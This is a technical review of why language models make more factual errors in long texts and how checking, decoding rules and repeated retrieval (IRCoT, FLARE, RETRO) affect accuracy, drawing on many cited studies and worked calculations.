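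Checking can achieve almost as much. Suppose the passages stay the same, but a checker catches 60% of the false sentences and never rejects a true one. The model rewrites each rejected sentence once, and the system accepts the second version without another check. Errors then reach the text in two ways, because the checker misses some and some rewrites are false:

0.05 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.0215

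The error rate falls to about 2.15%, and all ten sentences are correct 80% of the time. With the better passages as well, the error rate would be about 0.8%, and all ten sentences would be correct 92% of the time. Real checkers also reject some true sentences, which makes them less useful than the one assumed here.

The calculation assumes that a rewrite is as likely to be correct as any other sentence. That is optimistic when a model assigns a high probability to its mistake. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 22,267 short factual questions to five pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. When a model gave a wrong answer with an average token probability of at least 0.95, they sampled ten new answers to that question at temperature 0.7. In the instruction-tuned models, 68.4% of these errors were stable, meaning the model kept producing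 the same false name.

If the same share of rejected sentences were stable in the example, the error rate would be about 4.1% instead of 2.15%, and the chance of ten correct sentences would be 66%, not much better than with no checker. This estimate is pessimistic because such confident errors made up only 5% to 16% of the instruction-tuned models' wrong answers. A system can also fetch new passages before the rewrite, which may change the model's answer.

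Checking during a pause in generation, rather than after the whole text is written, lets the system remove a false sentence before the model builds on it. If a biography gets its subject's profession wrong in the second sentence, a system that checks only at the end may have to replace most of the text.

Stopping early is the easiest way for a system to appear more accurate. At the original error rate, it has a 77% chance of making no mistakes in five sentences, compared with 60% in ten, even though its individual sentences are no more reliable.

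### The likeliest sentence, the likeliest text and the true one

Qian and colleagues define the one-pass task as finding the most likely whole text, and DKGen's task as finding the most likely next sentence at each step. These can lead to different texts. Suppose a model can open with sentence A, which has a probability of 0.6, or sentence B, which has a probability of 0.4. The most likely continuation has a probability of 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. A system that picks the most likely sentence at each step opens with A and produces a text with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. It misses the most likely text, which opens with B and has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

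Beam search is therefore an exception to the rule that pausing changes nothing. In one pass, it can keep both openings and later pick B because B leads to a better text. If it has to pick one sentence before continuing, it picks A. A shorter target makes the search worse in this respect, although one-pass decoding doesn't reliably find the likeliest text either.

The most likely text is not always true, so missing it matters less than it otherwise would. *HACK* (2025) examined errors that models made despite having the knowledge to answer correctly, and found that models made between 9% and 43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Greedy decoding would tend to repeat these high-certainty errors.

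Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucinations to training and testing. If a model can't distinguish some false statements from facts, ordinary training will lead it to produce some of them. Most tests then reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so the guessing persists. This explanation doesn't depend on random sampling, and a shorter decoding target removes neither cause.

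The comparison by Huang and colleagues shows most clearly that a model's answers can become more determinate without becoming more accurate. Instruction tuning concentrated the models' probabilities on fewer answers. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors, while the tuned models made between 560 and 2,061, even though the researchers used greedy decoding throughout. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in every pair of base and tuned models. The chat format explains part of the increase in confident errors, but a smaller increase remained when the tuned models received the same kind of plain prompt as the base models.

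### Randomness within a sentence

Lee and colleagues, whom Qian and colleagues cite on growing randomness, base their argument on position within a sentence. At the start of a sentence, a model can write almost anything without saying something false. As the sentence continues, fewer words will keep it true, but ordinary sampling stays as random as before. In their example, "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", the first four words are harmless and the rest make a false claim.

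Their remedy, factual-nucleus sampling, is a variant of top-p sampling. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough of them to cover a share p of the total probability, and draws the next token from this set. Factual-nucleus sampling makes the share smaller as the sentence goes on. For the t-th token of a sentence, it uses

pₜ = max{ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹}

p is the starting share, λ sets how quickly the share shrinks, and ω is its minimum. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the share is 0.90 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and 0.73 for the third, and it reaches the minimum of 0.30 at the twelfth. After a full stop, it returns to 0.90.

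Lee and colleagues gave models 8,000 short true statements to continue, with a limit of 150 tokens. They then counted how many of the names, dates and other named entities in the output were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article. The results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters were:

| Decoding rule | Named-entity error | Repetition at the end of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% |
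| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% |
| Factual-nucleus sampling (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) | 42.1% | 7.1% |

These results support the premise that random choices cause factual errors. Factual-nucleus sampling came close to the accuracy of greedy decoding with much less repetition. But most of the errors remained even without randomness. Switching from top-p sampling to greedy decoding removed about a quarter of the errors in this model and a little over a third in the largest model, which has 530 billion parameters and whose error rate fell from 33.3% to 20.9%. Under greedy decoding, the largest model credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks. Both write similar books, so the model had probably learned the wrong association.

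None of this shows that randomness grows with the length of a text. The formula is the same for the tenth sentence as for the first, and the reported error rates combine early and late sentences. One comparison counts against the idea. Lee and colleagues tested a version without the return to 0.90 after each full stop, so the share kept shrinking throughout the text. If randomness did more harm in later sentences, this version should have been clearly more accurate, but its error was 41.1%, against 41.5% for the same settings with the reset (neither version had a minimum). The reset mainly reduced repetition, from 30.7% to 10.3%.

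The argument also doesn't support writing sentences separately. If errors are more likely near the end of a sentence, that holds whether the sentence is written alone or as part of an article. Factual-nucleus sampling addresses the problem by changing the sampling rule, and it works in a single pass.

### Does randomness grow with length?

In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), Braverman and colleagues measured the entropy of each new word and reported that it rose as two early language models, one of them GPT-2, generated more text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), Cao, Valiant and Liang repeated the measurement on base models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens.

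Entropy per token rose as the models generated longer text. On human-written text, their average surprisal per token stayed level or fell slightly, so the increase comes from the models' own output rather than from length itself. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally produces a rare token, which becomes part of its context and makes later tokens harder to predict. Larger models did hardly better on the Wikipedia passages and stories but improved on code.

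This is the best support for what Qian and colleagues say about long texts, but it doesn't support their remedy. Stopping after each sentence leaves the strange sentence in the context, and DKGen passes all its earlier sentences back to the model. Only deleting or rewriting the strange sentence would remove the cause.

The increase may also matter less in present systems. Cao and colleagues found that both a lower temperature and instruction tuning reduce entropy, and that the largest tuned models had too little entropy. Yang and colleagues observed the opposite trend in Llama models, mostly using top-p sampling at 0.9. The estimated number of plausible next tokens usually fell as the text grew, in both base and instruction-tuned models. The two results are probably compatible, because top-p sampling discards the rare tokens that Cao and colleagues blame for the increase.

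Instruction-tuned models can also be less sensitive to sampling settings than base models. In a test on science questions by Yang and colleagues, the accuracy of the base Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0% to 63.5% when they switched from a cautious setting to unrestricted sampling at temperature 1. The instruction-tuned version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B was still quite sensitive after tuning, falling from 63.0% to 50.5%.

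Long texts can deteriorate even when there is little randomness. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had ten models write 16,000 tokens of fiction and another model rate the quality of each part from 1 to 10. At temperature 1, ratings fell from about 5 at the start to about 2.5 at the end, and the sampling rule made hardly any difference. Texts declined just as much under a rule that was close to greedy decoding because it typically left only one candidate token at each step. The researchers prevented the models from ending their stories, which probably made the decline worse, and the ratings measure quality, not factual accuracy. But factual precision also falls with length under greedy decoding, so sampling can't fully explain that decline either.

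### How passages narrow the next sentence

The best argument for DKGen rests on the evidence it supplies rather than the length of the target. A passage that states where Biden studied makes the next sentence more determinate by making the true answer more likely. Shorter targets help indirectly, because the system has to stop generating before it can supply such a passage.

Earlier work links uncertainty to hallucination. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, trained a model to write one-sentence descriptions of Wikipedia tables and ranked the sentences by their average entropy per token. Human judges found that 99.0% of the sentences in the 5% with the lowest entropy were faithful to the table, compared with 78.9% in a middle group and 41.3% in the highest 5%. Image captions showed a similar pattern. In one captioning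 model, none of the verbs the model was least uncertain about were wrong for the picture, while 31% of those it was most uncertain about were.

Xiao and Wang also explain that the link between entropy and error can't be exact, because some uncertainty is only about wording and doesn't reflect the risk of a false word. A model that gives similar probabilities to "born in Scranton" and "a native of Scranton" has high entropy but little risk of error. A simple table may also make a sentence both more predictable and easier to get right, so lowering entropy by other means, such as a lower temperature, might improve accuracy much less than the figures suggest.

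Token entropy is a weaker sign of error in long answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested how well it separates invented names, dates and citations from real ones. They measured this by AUC, the chance that an invented item has higher entropy than a real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For two Llama models, AUC was 0.84 and 0.94 on short trivia questions but only 0.71 and 0.74 on LongFact, and about 0.65 on long medical answers. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states reached about 0.85 or more on both kinds of long answer, so those states contained information about errors that token entropy didn't capture.

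Giving the model fewer passages might also reduce uncertainty. Roush and colleagues hid facts in novels and asked models to retrieve them. The entropy of the answer's first token rose from 0.02 nats in a text of 8,000 tokens to 0.37 in one of a million (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The systems compared with DKGen received only five passages, so input length probably affected them much less. Yang and colleagues found that adding context can raise uncertainty, for instance when the prompt contains many prohibitions.

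Sampling randomness may do little harm when a model has already been given the relevant text. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed most models' scores for faithfulness to the supplied text by no more than 0.02. The exception was Falcon-7B, an older model, whose similarity to the correct answer fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. These scores measure overall similarity, so a single wrong date could easily go undetected.

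DKGen may also benefit from training on single sentences and their supporting passages, which could teach the model to rely on its evidence more directly than training on whole articles and five passages would. It is plausible, though untested, that a model trained this way would be more accurate than one trained on articles, even if both were given the same passages when generating text.

Both defences depend on retrieving the right passage. If the system supplies a passage about Biden's later professorship at the University of Pennsylvania, the model may give "Pennsylvania" a probability of 0.98 as the place where he studied. The entropy would then be as low as with the correct passage, but the sentence would be false.

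## Why longer answers contain a larger share of errors

Longer answers from language models tend to contain a larger share of false claims, not just more of them. Later sentences must therefore be less reliable than earlier ones, and what a system can gain by stopping after each sentence depends on why they are less reliable.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested three explanations in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. The first is error propagation, in which an early mistake leads to others because the model keeps later text consistent with the mistake. The second is that accuracy falls simply because the model has a longer text to take into account. The third is what they call facts exhaustion. A model starts with the facts it recalls most reliably, and if the answer has to continue, it moves on to details it recalls less reliably and eventually guesses.

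Under all three, a pause that changes nothing does no good. They differ on what a system should do during the pause:

| Explanation | Replacing a false sentence before continuing | Choosing new passages for each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Error propagation | Protects later sentences too | Helps by preventing some early mistakes |
| Long context | Corrects only that sentence | Helps if it leaves the model with less to read |
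| Facts exhaustion | Often produces another guess | Supplies the missing facts |

### Shorter and longer answers from GPT-4o

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, varying only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. Precision on biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. All runs used greedy decoding, so sampling randomness can't have caused the decline.

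A rough calculation suggests that most of the drop in the biographies' precision comes right after the first hundred words, and that precision then stays almost level. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and a longer biography repeats the content of a shorter one, the second hundred words have a precision of about 89.9% and the last three hundred about 89.4%.

The four-point decline is small compared with the checker's error rate. BAFE, the checker Zhao and colleagues built, looks for each claim on a Wikipedia page and then, if necessary, in the results of one Google search. It disagreed with the majority of three human judges on about 11% of claims. These mistakes would exaggerate the decline if they were more common in longer biographies. That is possible because longer biographies probably contain more obscure claims, and BAFE may fail to confirm some that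 are true.

They tested error propagation in two ways. The first was to mark each claim in a biography as 0 if supported and 1 if not, and to measure how strongly the marks of claims k places apart go together:

rₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the mark of claim t and x̄ is the average mark in that biography. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. Even the 0.1 may not be due to propagation, since neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence and can share one mistake. But the formula subtracts each biography's average, so the correlation would largely fail to reflect an early error that made all the later text worse.

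The other test could detect such an effect. The researchers made the first sentence of each biography less accurate, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The precision of the second sentence fell only from 92.01% to 91.50%. Precision across everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.79% to 91.17%.

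This was a mild intervention, because the precision of the first sentence fell only from 97.08% to 82.95% and most of its claims were still true. Few later sentences in a biography depend on a birth date, but a wrong profession can affect nearly all of them, as in the false but consistent biography that Fan, Duan and Xu describe.

To test the effect of a long context, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections and scored only the second, which always covered the person's career in 200 words. When they lengthened the first section, on early life, from 100 to about 400 words, the precision of the career section went from 92.50% to 92.26%. When the first section covered personal life instead, lengthening it took the precision from 92.49% to 92.79%. These results are also evidence against error propagation, because a longer first section almost certainly contains more false claims,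 yet the career section was not measurably less precise.

The test of facts exhaustion kept each answer at about 400 words. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one topic, such as early life, or 200 words on each of two topics. The researchers then pooled the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. For every pair of topics, precision was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher when each answer covered both. For early life and career, it rose from 86.02% to 88.27%. Precision was therefore lower when the model had to write more about one topic, even though the total length was the same.

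Facts exhaustion predicts this result, but the result doesn't directly show what information GPT-4o had. One example in the paper fits the explanation poorly. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o incorrectly wrote that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. Its 100-word biography had him in that post from February 2010. The model could evidently produce a different date for the same event, so it had not simply run out of information about it.

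The study also covers only one model, answers of up to about 500 words, and text written without retrieved passages. The tests of the three explanations used only biographies.

### Defending an early mistake

Error propagation was much stronger in an earlier study of a different kind of task. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The models had to decide whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a series of flights connected two cities. They began more than 95% of their answers with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 16.6% correctly.

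The models then supported their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false supporting claims when they were presented separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, in which a model makes a mistake and then adds others that it would not otherwise make. They used greedy decoding, and sampling at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 gave similar results.

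These questions leave a model no truthful way to continue after a wrong answer. Once it has written that a prime number isn't prime, any factorization it offers in support must be false. A biographer who gets a birth date wrong, however, can still write hundreds of true sentences. Zhang and colleagues also chose questions that a model can't reliably answer in a single step, which made a wrong first word likely. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced error rates to at most 10% on the prime questions and 30% on the flight questions.

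The two studies are therefore compatible. Zhang and colleagues only hypothesize that snowballing also occurs in open-ended text, although systems that reject a doubtful segment before continuing rely on this being true. It probably does happen over short stretches of a biography. For example, if a model writes that someone won a prize they never won, the next sentence may well give a year and a reason for the award.

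### Late errors with the source in view

Models become less accurate towards the end of a long answer even when they are given the source text, so running out of remembered facts can't be the whole explanation. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They split each summary into atomic claims, used another model to score how well the source supported each claim, and averaged the scores over each fifth of the summary.

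When Llama-3.1-8B wrote long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia texts, it scored 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary and 0.61 in the last. The last fifth was also the worst, or tied for worst, at every other document length. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Mistral-7B's summaries, however, were often weakest at the beginning, and for most document lengths their last fifth was about as good as the rest.

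To test whether the end of any summary contains less important and less clearly supported material, Yang, Yoon and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles. The scores dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while scores for Llama's summaries of such articles kept falling. The scoring may still exaggerate the decline, because it compares each claim with one part of the source at a time. A closing sentence that correctly combines several parts can therefore get a low score.

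The researchers suspect that a model's own text gradually draws its attention away from the source. As the summaries grew, attention shifted towards the generated text in most of the four models, but not in Mistral. This is a correlation. A decoding rule designed to make Llama follow the source more closely complicates the explanation, because it improved each of the first four fifths of the summaries but left the last fifth unchanged at 0.64.

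A remedy that worked better was to divide the source into chunks, summarize each one separately and merge the results. The gap between the last fifth and the average of the other four shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0. Like DKGen, this method has the model write a short text from a small amount of relevant evidence. Both methods shorten the text written at each step and the evidence for it, so the gain could come from either change.

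These scores measure whether the sources support each claim, so some of the unsupported claims may be correct. Even so, the decline suggests that a model given all the retrieved passages at the start may no longer be using them forty sentences later.

### Error position in studies from 2026

Newer studies confirm that errors become more common later in an answer, but researchers disagree about the cause. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested 11 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on biographies and other factual prompts, without retrieved passages. On the broadest set of prompts, the estimated error rate rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end for Qwen3-32B, and from 63% to about 72% for Qwen3-0.6B. The 32B model was therefore far more accurate at the end of its answers than the 0.6B model was at the start, but Chakrabarti concludes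 that larger models are less reliable because their error rate grows by a larger proportion.

False claims also came in runs. In answers by Qwen3-8B that mixed true and false claims, 50% of the claims that followed a false one were also false, compared with 29% of those that followed a supported one. The ratio of the two figures was 1.71 for this model and 1.08 for the smallest model. The ratio stayed above 1 under greedy decoding, so sampling doesn't explain the runs.

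Errors in neighbouring claims may not be snowballing, however. Such claims often concern the same obscure episode, and a model that knows little about it can get both wrong independently. Chakrabarti also used a larger model to adjust the smaller model's probabilities after the first false claim, which removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. This shows that many later errors were avoidable, but not that the first error caused them, because the adjustment kept adding information from a stronger model.

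In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) collected 111 answers in which one of three models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. This drop is not strong evidence for snowballing, because replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well. That control left 60.8% of answers free of later errors, compared with 54.6% for the correct fact.

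The preceding fact clearly affected what the models wrote next, but whether that fact was true made no detectable difference. Part of the improvement may also come from Sadi and colleagues choosing answers that had already gone wrong, since almost any new continuation was likely to look better. When they asked the 111 questions separately, the models answered only 2 correctly. The first error here came from missing knowledge, whereas the models in the snowballing study usually identified their false claims as false.

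The best evidence for error propagation comes from a task that requires no recall of facts. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks with a single correct long output and found that the models were more accurate early in the output than later. In one task, the model rewrites a DNA sequence by swapping A with T and C with G. The researchers corrupted or corrected letters the model had already written, then had it generate a later letter again. Corrupting earlier letters lowered accuracy on the later one, and correcting them raised it by a smaller amount. Errors anywhere in the earlier output affected accuracy about twice as much as errors in the last ten letters.

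Earlier mistakes may do more harm here because every letter is an example of the same rule. After many wrong replacements, a model may start to copy the wrong pattern from its own output, while a wrong date in a biography doesn't create a pattern for the next date.

Amit and colleagues also found that length had a separate effect on accuracy, about 95% of which had occurred by the 67th letter. If length also reduces accuracy early in biographies, Zhao and colleagues would have missed it, because their test of long context always put at least about 100 words before the career section. An early effect would also fit the calculation above, in which precision drops after the first hundred words and then levels off. Facts exhaustion fits that pattern equally well, because biographies usually open with the best-known facts, such as nationality and profession.

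### What to do at the pause

An experiment on Llama 2 compared several uses of a pause. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, had the 70-billion-parameter model write 500 biographies and looked for the point in each that best separated true claims from false ones. On average, the share of true claims before that point and the share of false claims after it came to 78%. Choosing the best point inflates this figure, but in more than 40% of the biographies the separation was clearer than chance would explain. The researchers then tried three remedies:

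| Method | Precision | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 44.6% | 44 |
| Stop at the best dividing point | 81.7% | 10 |
| Write five versions of each sentence and keep one | 53.3% | 40 |
| Ask a question-answering system once | 43.9% | 42 |
| Ask it as often as the model likes | 54.4% | 19 |

Stopping at the dividing point requires knowing which claims are true, so its result is only an upper limit on what stopping early could achieve. It also removes more than half of the true claims. The five-version method keeps the version that agrees best with other biographies the model has written of the same person. This raised precision by almost nine points without new evidence, so pausing can help even when a system only chooses among the model's own sentences. The gain comes from that choice rather than from the shorter target.

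Under the facts exhaustion hypothesis, the question-answering system should have helped, because it searched for evidence. A single question did not improve precision, and unlimited questions improved it mainly in much shorter texts. At a similar length, texts that were stopped early, without any new evidence, were about ten points more precise. Spataru and colleagues explain that the model asked questions when it was convenient rather than when it lacked information, and that it handled wrong replies poorly. The model had seen only one example of how to use the system, so this is a poor test of whether well-chosen passages help. It does show that access to evidence is not enough if the model has to decide when to use it.

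Wrong evidence can also override what a model already knows. In another experiment by Sadi and colleagues, small models read 31 lines of text containing one false statement about a fact they knew, such as the capital of Australia. The prompt told them to answer only from the text, as retrieval prompts often do. All the models with the usual attention-based design, except the smallest, repeated the false statement at least 93% of the time.

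For biographies and similar texts, missing knowledge is still the best-supported explanation of the decline in accuracy. If it is correct, new passages should improve accuracy, but a shorter target length alone should not. New passages should also help little in the opening sentences, where the model's knowledge is good, and more as the text moves on to details it covers less well. The summarization results suggest a further benefit late in a text, because the model doesn't have to pick out a passage supplied just before a sentence from everything it was given at the start.

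## What to search for before each sentence, and when

If late sentences are less accurate because the model lacks the facts for them, a system should search for what the next sentence needs. But the next sentence doesn't exist yet, so the system has to guess what it will be about. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, express the difficulty as a formula. Let x be the text so far, y the words that should come next, and d₁ to dₖ the documents that a search has returned. The most useful document is the one that makes y most probable:

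d* = arg max p(y | dᵢ, x), over the k documents

A system can't compute this while it is writing because it doesn't have y, so it needs a substitute. Ram and colleagues tried two and measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. Putting the top search result in front of the text lowered the smallest GPT-2 model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 37.5 to 29.6. Choosing among the top 16 results by how well each one predicted the last 16 tokens already written lowered it to 28.6. Choosing with a separate model, trained to predict which result would help with the coming words, lowered it to 26.8. DKGen's ranking loss trains a similar skill, but DKGen can apply it only to the passages from its single search.

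A system that searches again also needs a new query. Suppose a model is writing a biography of Joe Biden. It has just written that his family moved to Delaware in 1953, and the next sentence should say where he studied. These are the main options:

| Query | In the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Joe Biden | Finds the same passages every time |
| The last few tokens | moved to Delaware in 1953 | May leave out the subject |
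| The last sentence | His family moved to Delaware in 1953 | Describes the previous topic |
| A sub-question | Which university did Joe Biden attend? | The model has to think of asking it |
| A draft of the next sentence | Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania | A false draft can find misleading passages |

Sometimes the right query contains a name that isn't in the request. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and the Wikipedia text retrieved with this question doesn't mention the country. The system first has to find out that a company called Mack Rides built it, and then search for Mack Rides.

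### Searching with the text already written

Early systems used the text so far as the query and differed mainly in how often they searched. The most frequent schedule is a search before every token, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, used in kNN-LM. This system doesn't give the model passages to read. It finds stored contexts whose internal representations resemble the current one, looks at which tokens followed them, and mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

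p(next token) = λ × p_neighbours + (1 − λ) × p_model

Here λ sets the weight of the neighbours. The method lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles by 2.9 points, to 15.79, without further training, and it helped particularly with rare patterns such as facts. However, it must store a vector for every token in its collection, which Ram and colleagues consider demanding even for Wikipedia.

RETRO, described in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), searches once every 64 tokens, using the previous 64 as the query. For each match, the model receives the matching chunk and the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. The model can't search with a sentence it hasn't written yet, but the continuation partly gets around this. If the text so far resembles a stored text, the stored text's continuation is a reasonable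 guess at what comes next. The chunk and its continuation both improved the results.

Ram and colleagues searched every four tokens, with the last 32 tokens as the query, and put the best passage in front of the text. Perplexity fell as searches became more frequent, and was much higher when they searched only every 64 tokens. Query length involved a trade-off, and they suggest this is because a short query lacks context and a long one gives too little weight to the most recent words.

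Perplexity is a limited guide to factual accuracy here. Ram and colleagues computed it on text that people had written, so their queries never contained a model's mistakes. When a model searches with text it has generated, a false sentence can lead to the wrong passages for the next one.

IRCoT, a system by Trivedi and colleagues for answering questions that require several steps of reasoning, searches after every sentence. It first searches with the question. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, and the system searches with that sentence and adds the new paragraphs to those already collected, up to a total of 15. These steps repeat until the model states an answer or has written eight sentences. A separate step then answers the question from the collected paragraphs.

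With GPT-3, searching again after each sentence of reasoning found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single search on four sets of questions. Answers improved by 7 to 13 points of F1 (here the overlap of words with the correct answer) on three of the sets but not on the fourth. Trivedi and colleagues checked the reasoning for 40 questions from each set by hand. Compared with a single search, 50% fewer answers contained a factual error on HotpotQA and 40% fewer on 2WikiMultihopQA. In the examples they give, a single search tends to prevent errors in the first sentence but not in later ones.

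Jiang and colleagues, who built FLARE, got a different result when they used the previous sentence as the search query. On 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, 39.0% of the answers exactly matched the reference, compared with 39.4% with a single retrieval. They suggest that the previous sentence often concerns a different person or relation from the next.

Two example questions in their paper show when this matters. For "Why did the founder of Versus die?", the first sentence of the answer names Gianni Versace, so it works very well as a query for the next sentence. Another question asks whether Kurram Garhi and Trojkrsti are in the same country, but a sentence saying that Kurram Garhi is in Pakistan is a poor query for finding out where Trojkrsti is.

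A difference in design may also explain the weaker result. IRCoT keeps every passage it has found, while Jiang and colleagues discarded the earlier passages at each new search. A passage about Trojkrsti found in the first search could be gone by the time the model needed it. Jiang and colleagues say their versions of earlier methods are not exact reproductions.

### Searching with a draft of the next sentence

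FLARE has the model draft the next sentence, which may contain errors, and then searches with that draft. Jiang and colleagues used text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, without further training.

1. Search with the user's request and write the first sentence from the results.
2. Draft the next sentence without any passages.
3. Check the probability of every token in the draft. If each is at least θ, keep the draft and go back to step 2.
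4. Otherwise, turn the draft into a query. Either remove every token with a probability below a second threshold, β, or have another model write a question about each doubtful phrase.
5. Search, put the results in front of the request, and write the sentence again.
6. Go back to step 2 until the answer is complete.

With θ = 0, the system never searches after the first sentence, and with θ = 1 it searches before almost every sentence. Jiang and colleagues set θ to 0.8 on three of their four tasks and to 0.4 on the fourth. They set β to 0.4.

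Their main example is a draft sentence that wrongly says Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania. Searching with that sentence could bring up passages about his professorship there, which would seem to confirm the mistake. The system can instead remove the doubtful name from the query, leaving only that Biden attended a university, or search with the question "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" Either query has a good chance of finding the University of Delaware.

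Whether this works depends on how confident the model is in its mistake. If "Pennsylvania" has a probability of 0.3, FLARE searches and leaves the name out of the query. At 0.6 it still searches, but the name is above β, so it stays in a masked query and can mislead the search. At 0.9, if the other tokens are also above 0.8, FLARE keeps the false sentence without searching. Huang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models make such confident errors often enough to matter.

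The trigger also responds to uncertainty about wording alone. A single token below the threshold starts a search, so longer sentences are more likely to trigger one. If each token independently has a 97% chance of reaching the threshold, a 10-token sentence avoids a search 74% of the time and a 25-token sentence 47% of the time.

A sentence that FLARE accepts in step 3 isn't based on a retrieved passage, so it may be true but isn't grounded. FLARE also doesn't check the rewritten sentence in step 5 against the passages retrieved for it.

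### What FLARE improved

Jiang and colleagues compared FLARE with other methods on four tasks. The table gives exact match for the first three tasks and UniEval, an automatic factual consistency score, for the fourth.

| Method | Two-step questions (2WikiMultihopQA) | Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | Ambiguous questions (ASQA) | Open-ended summaries (WikiAsp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 28.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 | 47.1 |
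| Single retrieval | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 | 52.4 |
| Previous 16 tokens | 43.2 | 71.2 | 39.9 | 51.8 |
| Previous sentence | 39.0 | 71.0 | 39.9 | 52.6 |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 | 53.4 |

FLARE scored highest on every task, but its lead over single retrieval was 11.6 points on two-step questions, 1.3 on ambiguous questions, and 1.0 on summaries, the task closest to the long texts that sentence-by-sentence generation is meant to improve. Retrieving once raised the summaries' consistency score by 5.3 points, and FLARE raised it by another 1.0.

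Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. A two-step question has a definite goal, which keeps the drafts on topic, while open-ended text is harder to write and to score. Two-step questions also suit repeated searching unusually well, because the second search often needs a name that only the first can supply. For a biography, the system usually has its best search term, the person's name, from the start.

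Jiang and colleagues also tested FLARE on two other datasets, where it brought no significant gain. Replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations, average about 20 tokens, so there is little opportunity for a second search. Neither single retrieval nor FLARE was significantly better than no retrieval on ELI5, which asks for in-depth explanations. Jiang and colleagues mention known problems with ELI5, including that its answers are hard to ground in retrieved text and hard to evaluate.

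The large gain on two-step questions came mostly from using a draft of the next sentence as the query. When the system searched before every sentence, using the full draft instead of the full previous sentence raised exact match from 39.0 to 48.8. Removing doubtful tokens from the draft raised it to 51.0, or 11 more exact matches in 500 questions. Drafts probably work well as queries because even a false one usually names the right subject and the right kind of fact. Drafts with doubtful tokens removed and written questions performed about equally.

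Reading more passages in total could explain part of the gain, but it can't be the main reason. On two-step questions, only two documents fitted into the prompt at a time, so single retrieval had two documents for the whole answer, while FLARE could have two new ones for each sentence. Searching with the previous sentence could also bring in two new documents each time, yet it brought no improvement.

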